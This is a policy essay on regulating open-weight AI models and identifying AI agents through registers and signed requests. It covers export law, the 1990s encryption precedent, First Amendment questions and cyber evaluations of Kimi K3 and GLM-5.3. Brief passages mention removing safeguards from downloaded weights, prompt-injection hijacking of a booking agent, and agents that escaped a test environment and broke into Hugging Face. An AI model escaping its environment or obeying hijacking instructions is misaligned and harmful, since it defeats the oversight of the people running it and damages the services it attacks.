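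New AI abilities take longer to reach ordinary home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a good gaming computer could run a model comparable to Mythos 5 by about June 2027. But the finding is more than a year old and concerns general ability, and long hacking tasks may be harder for small models.

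### What the best downloadable models can do

In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

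The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never took full control of that software. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the flaws.

GLM-5.3, which followed in August, has done more damaging work. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Z.ai said the model had beaten Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI's combined measure, which put GLM-5.3 at least six months behind, is a better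 guide because a developer can choose which result to advertise.

Much less is public about biology. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 92.9% of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the results don't show that the model could help a novice make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

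Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards, so a model's refusal of a request during testing is weak evidence that a determined owner couldn't get it to comply.

### Where the law could still act

A government could intervene before a company publishes a model's weights, at the websites that host them, when someone buys hardware to run them, or after a user causes harm.

| Point of control | Effect on copies already made | Effect on publishers abroad |
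|---|---|---|
| Before publication | None | None, unless their own government acts |
| Download sites | Makes new downloads less convenient | Keeps their models off domestic sites only |
| Sale of hardware | Limits who can run the largest models | Same, because users still need hardware |
| After harm | Punishes users who are caught | Seldom reaches the publisher |

The first point is the most promising for new models, because so few companies can train a leading one. A power to block releases, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would achieve little if officials used it a day late. Publishers can also choose to hold back a release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work.

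American rules mostly stop applying once a model's weights are published. Export law excludes "published" information, as Lawfare explains, so a company that needs a licence to send something to one foreign customer may not need one to publish it. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Its own voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

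A stricter American law still wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models. Lawfare calls the release the market's response, although Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. Foreign customers who had just lost access to Claude could download GLM-5.2 for free as a fairly capable substitute.

The Chinese government could stop these companies, but it hasn't decided how far it wants to go. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against looking only at the call to encourage open source.

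In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Officials therefore couldn't use the rules to recall Kimi K3, but they might be able to stop a new model before its first release. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after the draft appeared, so the proposal hasn't ended open releases.

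### Websites, hardware and the courts

Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading AI models, is American, so Congress could require it to remove dangerous models or check who downloads them. Such a rule could also cover Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, according to Xinhua. It would stop some casual users and most companies with a legal department, but everyone else could use a foreign site. Chinese platforms such as AtomGit have more than 11 million registered users.

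People can also pass copies to each other. The four-bit version of Kimi K3 would take about three hours to transfer over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second, and it fits on a pocket-sized drive. Chinese open-weight language models have more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. Many of those are repeats by the same users or automated systems, but no government could collect all the copies.

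Hardware controls are the only ones that could also apply to old copies and foreign models, because anyone running them needs a computer. Sellers could record who buys machines with more than a terabyte of fast memory, much as chip tracking would record where exported chips are. Private buyers of such machines are fairly rare. But a rule strict enough to cover a 70-billion-weight model would put gamers and film editors under suspicion, and it wouldn't affect computers people already own. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For hardware, those are probably large machines and rented ones, but controls on them would stop working for each dangerous ability once a model small enough to run on other machines had it.

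Prosecutors don't need to know which model an attacker used, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime with any software. A legislature could also make it a crime to possess certain models' weights without a licence, but the police would usually find the weights only while investigating something else, as with home-made guns. The offence might persuade a careless firm to delete an unlicensed model, since its staff could report it, but it would hardly deter an attacker.

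### Encryption software in the 1990s

The closest precedent is the American attempt to control exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition. People could use it freely within the United States, but they needed a State Department licence to send it abroad, and putting it on the internet could count as doing so.

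The controls worked on companies. To comply, Netscape sold its web browser abroad with 40-bit encryption keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while American customers could get stronger 128-bit keys. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

Export controls didn't stop people from copying encryption software abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP for free, and it soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. The rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a later version by scanning thousands of printed pages.

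Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. He had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it, but the government said he needed a licence. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. By the end of the appeal, the Commerce Department had taken charge of the controls and the case was called *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

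In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules and let people publish encryption source code after merely notifying officials. Because the opinion was withdrawn, it is not binding precedent, as Mark and Scher (2025) stress in *Governing AI R&D*.

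Copying, foreign competition and lobbying by software companies probably did as much as the Bernstein court case to end American export controls on encryption. Downloadable models also spread by copying, and American companies again complain that restrictions would hand the market to foreign competitors. Just Security argues that limits on American open models would push users around the world towards Chinese ones.

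But the comparison with encryption software is weaker in other respects. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are far fewer original publishers to control. Model weights are also too large to print in a book. At 3,000 characters a page, the four-bit version of Kimi K3 would fill more than 400 million pages.

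Failing to control models could also do much more harm than failing to control encryption. Encryption mainly protects its users, and governments feared it because it would stop them reading some messages. A model can find flaws and carry out attacks. Delay is also more useful for models, because it gives defenders time to repair flaws, whereas encryption that was secure when published might protect a criminal for decades.

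### Are weights speech?

A licensing requirement for publishing weights in the United States would face Bernstein's argument again. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before speaking. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary.

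In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) replies that people use source code to exchange ideas, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. No programmer could learn Moonshot's views by reading the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up its model's weights.

The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects them, since people can't read a compressed music file either, and the song in it is still protected. A better distinction is that the musician chose the song. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that everyone at the company that made it rejects, so its answers aren't easily understood as one human communicating with another. The essay still accepts that some laws on weights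 could be unconstitutional.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech likely protects algorithms but not model weights. They expect a licensing system with proper procedures to survive even if courts rule that weights are protected too. Banning a scientist from publishing research on how to train a dangerous model would be much harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Officials might therefore be able to stop a company from releasing a model but not from publishing how to train it.

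Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the law unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licence for weights. Judging by the Ninth Circuit's complaints about the encryption rules, these could be published criteria, a firm deadline and a quick appeal to a court. They would make a licence fairer even if weights turned out not to be speech. However, the regulator might struggle to finish testing a complicated model before the deadline.

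### Should governments restrict open weights?

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories. The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that businesses and universities can adapt open models instead of training their own, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that more competition should lower prices.

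Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, because they sell chips, cloud services or software that customers use with them. But open models still have several real benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and the supplier can't suddenly withdraw it the way Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

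The letter admits that publishers lose control of their weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find problems in an open model that its developer missed. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

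The strength of that reply depends on what the model can do. A software company can fix a flaw within days once somebody finds it, so a widely available model may eventually make the company's products safer. People's vulnerability to a new disease has no comparable fix. Restrictions on models that could help make biological weapons are therefore easier to justify, even if they delay the spread of that ability by only half a year.

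Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google later signed the letter but Anthropic did not. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic and the signatories disagree mainly about the few models that do have such capabilities. Tech Policy Press published an argument similar to Amodei's, that a ban would be a terrible idea but open models shouldn't be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

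Those duties have to be ones a publisher can carry out. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that they should depend on what each party knows and controls. California had required operating system providers to collect users' ages, then exempted those who distribute software that anyone may copy and modify, since many of them have no user accounts. Similarly, a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, and delay publication if the results are bad, but it can't monitor what a stranger does with a copy at home. A law that required such monitoring would in effect ban open weights.

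## Identifying AI agents where they act

An enforcer can't see a model running on a private computer. But an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages, needs websites, banks and phone companies to carry out many of those actions. If these organisations first asked who is answerable for the agent, they would act as gatekeepers, and the regulator wouldn't have to find the computer running it.

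### A register of agents

Hadfield proposes a register for AI agents as well as one for frontier models. Suppose an agent orders 5,000 lamps from a factory and nobody pays. The factory could sue whoever sent the agent, but it may have no way to find out who that is. Governments solved a similar problem for companies by requiring them to register a name and an address for legal papers, so that a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants agents to have the same kind of public, lasting identification.

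American law already tends to hold the people and organisations behind an agent responsible. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that a Californian statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps claimants only if they can identify a defendant.

Hadfield would enforce this register in the same way as the one for models. Businesses would have to check it, and the government could cut off an agent by revoking its registration. Private registers could do some of this, but they bind only their own members, and a faulty agent can also harm people who never joined, such as a neighbour whose phone it rings all night.

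Registration alone doesn't test whether an agent is fit to act. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell suggests a licence, modelled on a payment card, for agents that spend money or sign contracts. Users would prove their legal identity to the licensing body and be responsible for what their agents did. Sellers would have to check the licence. An agent that only fills in forms wouldn't need one. Britain's authorisation rules for some financial agents are a step in this direction, though they cover the business that builds the agent.

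### Which agent is it?

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifying each instance of a model, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions, for example because an attacker has slipped instructions into one of them. The ID would be a unique string of characters with information attached, such as the model's test results, past incidents, and which other agents started the instance.

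The last item could help the police. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several others, perhaps with different hosts, to share the work. The phone company records the ID of each agent that calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent and ask its host who the user was. Investigators could often trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs may mainly save time. A careful scammer could also break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

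### One request from start to finish

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books flights. The company enters its name, its address for legal papers and the agent's web address in a public register. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at that web address and keeps the other secret.

A customer asks the agent to buy a ticket to Lisbon for no more than £200. When it contacts the airline, the agent's software attaches the web address, the time, an expiry time and a signature calculated with the secret key. The airline's computer fetches the published key, checks the signature, and looks up the web address in the register to find out who is answerable for the agent.

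Meunier and Major (2026) specify the signing and checking, but not the register, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They stress that a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that the customer approved the purchase.

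The airline therefore needs evidence of the customer's permission too. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises services to check that the permission covers this exact action and is still valid. They should then apply their own limits and ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. In the example, the airline would refuse to sell the agent a £900 ticket even if the signature were valid.

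| What the airline finds | What it can conclude | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, current registration | A registered company's key signed the request | Accept if the customer's permission covers it |
| Valid signature, no registration | The sender has a key published at that web address | Allow searches but not purchases |
| Valid signature, suspended registration | The authority has found a problem | Refuse |
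| Signature that fails the check | Someone altered the message, or the sender lacks the right key | Refuse, or ask for a new signature |
| No signature | Nothing about whether the sender is a person or an agent | Treat as an ordinary visitor, with limits |

Anyone with a transmitter can broadcast a false serial number under Remote ID for drones. A signature is much harder to fake, but in the simplest form that the draft permits, a signature covers the name of the airline's website and not the contents of the request. Anyone who managed to copy the signature could attach it to a different booking until it expired, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent that spends money should therefore also sign the purchase details, which the draft allows.

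Cancelling a stolen key can also be slow. The company can remove the key from its web address, but each website may keep accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy. If services checked a register before every large payment, a suspension could take effect sooner.

The draft doesn't stop an operator with a bad reputation from abandoning one web address and setting up another. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A register would make switching addresses to escape a bad reputation harder, because the operator would also need a new legal identity or have to use someone else's.

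### What exists in 2026

Signed requests are already in use, although the standard is unfinished. The internet company Cloudflare checks them on behalf of websites. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" that act for individual users, unlike bots that work for one company. Cloudflare also runs a directory that lists the web address of each bot's keys and whether its operator or end users control it. No law requires operators to be listed.

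It is unclear how many bots sign their requests. Google signs only part of its bot traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figure that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in early June, the first time bots had made more requests than people. Many of these bots are crawlers that copy pages for search engines or AI training.

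Cloudflare could speed up adoption by blocking the unsigned agents it detects on new websites unless the owner chooses otherwise. It already treats AI training crawlers this way, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Payment networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures, which shops can check against the keys of agents Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them a token to use instead of the customer's card number. These networks can enforce their rules unusually well because they can decline payments. They have much less influence over an agent that sends messages or posts reviews without buying anything.

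Governments have mostly produced only drafts. In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister announced plans for digital identities that would, for example, let an agent view data but not make payments, or make payments only up to a set amount (Estonian government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*). The draft law that followed was narrower. It would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, and at first each individual could register one agent and companies could not register any (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026).

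Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It was right on its main technical point, that a code in a register doesn't make an agent secure unless the agent can also prove the code is its own, with something as strong as the signature on an Estonian identity card. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, but the cabinet backed the bill on November 12. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) says the bill would "let people register" a code, so registration seems to be voluntary.

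In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. Large platforms would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as their users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The companies providing the agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they protect users' data, follow instructions and keep auditable records. The commission could remove companies that broke the rules. In the June discussion draft, the duty to admit agents covered platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers (DLA Piper, 2026).

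The bill thus rewards registration, which should appeal to companies with agents that big shopping sites now turn away. However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls a user's own browser and appears to the platform as that user. The bill is still in committee.

China's registration rules treat agents like any other generative AI service, according to Forkast. The American government hasn't settled how to identify even its own agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official who wants digital IDs for them, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

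### A business, a hobbyist and an attacker

A business that wants shops and banks to accept its agent has every reason to register, because registering costs little and impostors can't easily damage its reputation if services check signatures. A registered business's agent can still cause trouble by accident. If a web page contains hidden instructions that hijack the travel company's agent, the agent's requests will still carry the company's genuine signature. The airline's spending limit may stop the purchase, and the airline can look up whom to call in the register.

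Suppose a hobbyist runs a downloaded model at home to watch for cheap concert tickets, and a set-up mistake makes it send a small ticket site 50 requests a second. The site can slow down or block traffic that arrives this fast without a signature, and the hobbyist will probably notice and fix the problem. Chan and colleagues worry that people who run their own agents could be locked out of services if IDs are hard to get. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated the security certificates websites need. If the software for running agents requested an ID automatically, most hobbyists would have one without thinking about it, much as most drone flyers broadcast Remote ID because the drone does it for them.

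An attacker would leave out the signature and pose as a person. The agent can operate an ordinary browser, perhaps with a stolen password, and Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs (puzzles or behaviour checks meant to tell people from machines), but AI models now get past many of them. The attacker could also borrow or steal a registered ID. Chan and colleagues warn that its innocent owner could then be accused, so investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive.

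Services can still limit the damage without knowing whether they are dealing with a person or an AI agent. For example, a bank can hold a large transfer to a new account until the customer confirms it on another device. Such checks also protect against human thieves, and a bank can introduce them without waiting for a register.

### Refusing everyone without identification

A service could try to stop the attacker by refusing every visitor that doesn't identify itself. This is easy if the service deals only with agents, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, but harder if people use it too, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests either. By Cloudflare's figures, a typical site that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away the 42.5% that come from people. Those people would then have to identify themselves even to read a train timetable.

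Chan and colleagues therefore recommend asking for IDs mainly where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it makes a big payment or phones a stranger, and still letting agents without IDs use services. Requiring IDs for payments would change little for people, because banks already know their customers. It would change much more on a forum where people anonymously discuss an illness or criticise their government. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. An ID that an agent uses for months could let companies follow its owner from site to site, as cookies do.

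Personhood credentials, an idea set out by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues in 2024, are meant to let people prove they are human without giving a name. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives her only one credential, which depends on a secret number stored on her phone. When she joins a forum, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret number and the forum's name. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, like the one used to prove age, that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential.

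A user gets the same pseudonym every time she returns to a forum, so a ban will last. Another site sees a different pseudonym and can't connect the two. The forum would also easily spot someone selling proofs in bulk, a weakness of anonymous age checks, because it would see the same pseudonym each time.

The credential proves that a person obtained it, but that person may have handed it to an agent. It therefore mostly limits how many accounts an attacker can open. An attacker who wants 1,000 accounts on the forum needs credentials from 1,000 people. If each rents one out for $20, the accounts cost $20,000, which is too much for most spammers but not for somebody stealing millions from a bank. An attacker with a single target may need only one account. If several issuers each give everyone a credential, the price falls.

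Anonymity also prevents victims from suing whoever harmed them, even though the forum can ban the pseudonym. Personhood credentials therefore don't provide the accountability that Hadfield wants, and they suit a forum better than a bank.

### Harms that bypass the check

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a service's software doesn't have to pass its identity check. An ID check wouldn't have stopped anyone from exploiting October's PHP flaws, for example. The roughly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got in by exploiting flaws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI reported five days later that its agents were responsible. IDs might have shortened that delay if the agents had carried them, but the agents had escaped from a test environment and weren't using the site as customers.

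Other dangerous work involves no outside service until late, if at all. Someone with a downloaded model can, while offline, search a copy of a program for flaws, write malicious software or ask for help designing a pathogen. To make the pathogen, they may have to order DNA or laboratory equipment. The supplier can then check the customer and the order, but it has to recognise the danger from what the person is buying, because a person can place the order without using an AI agent.
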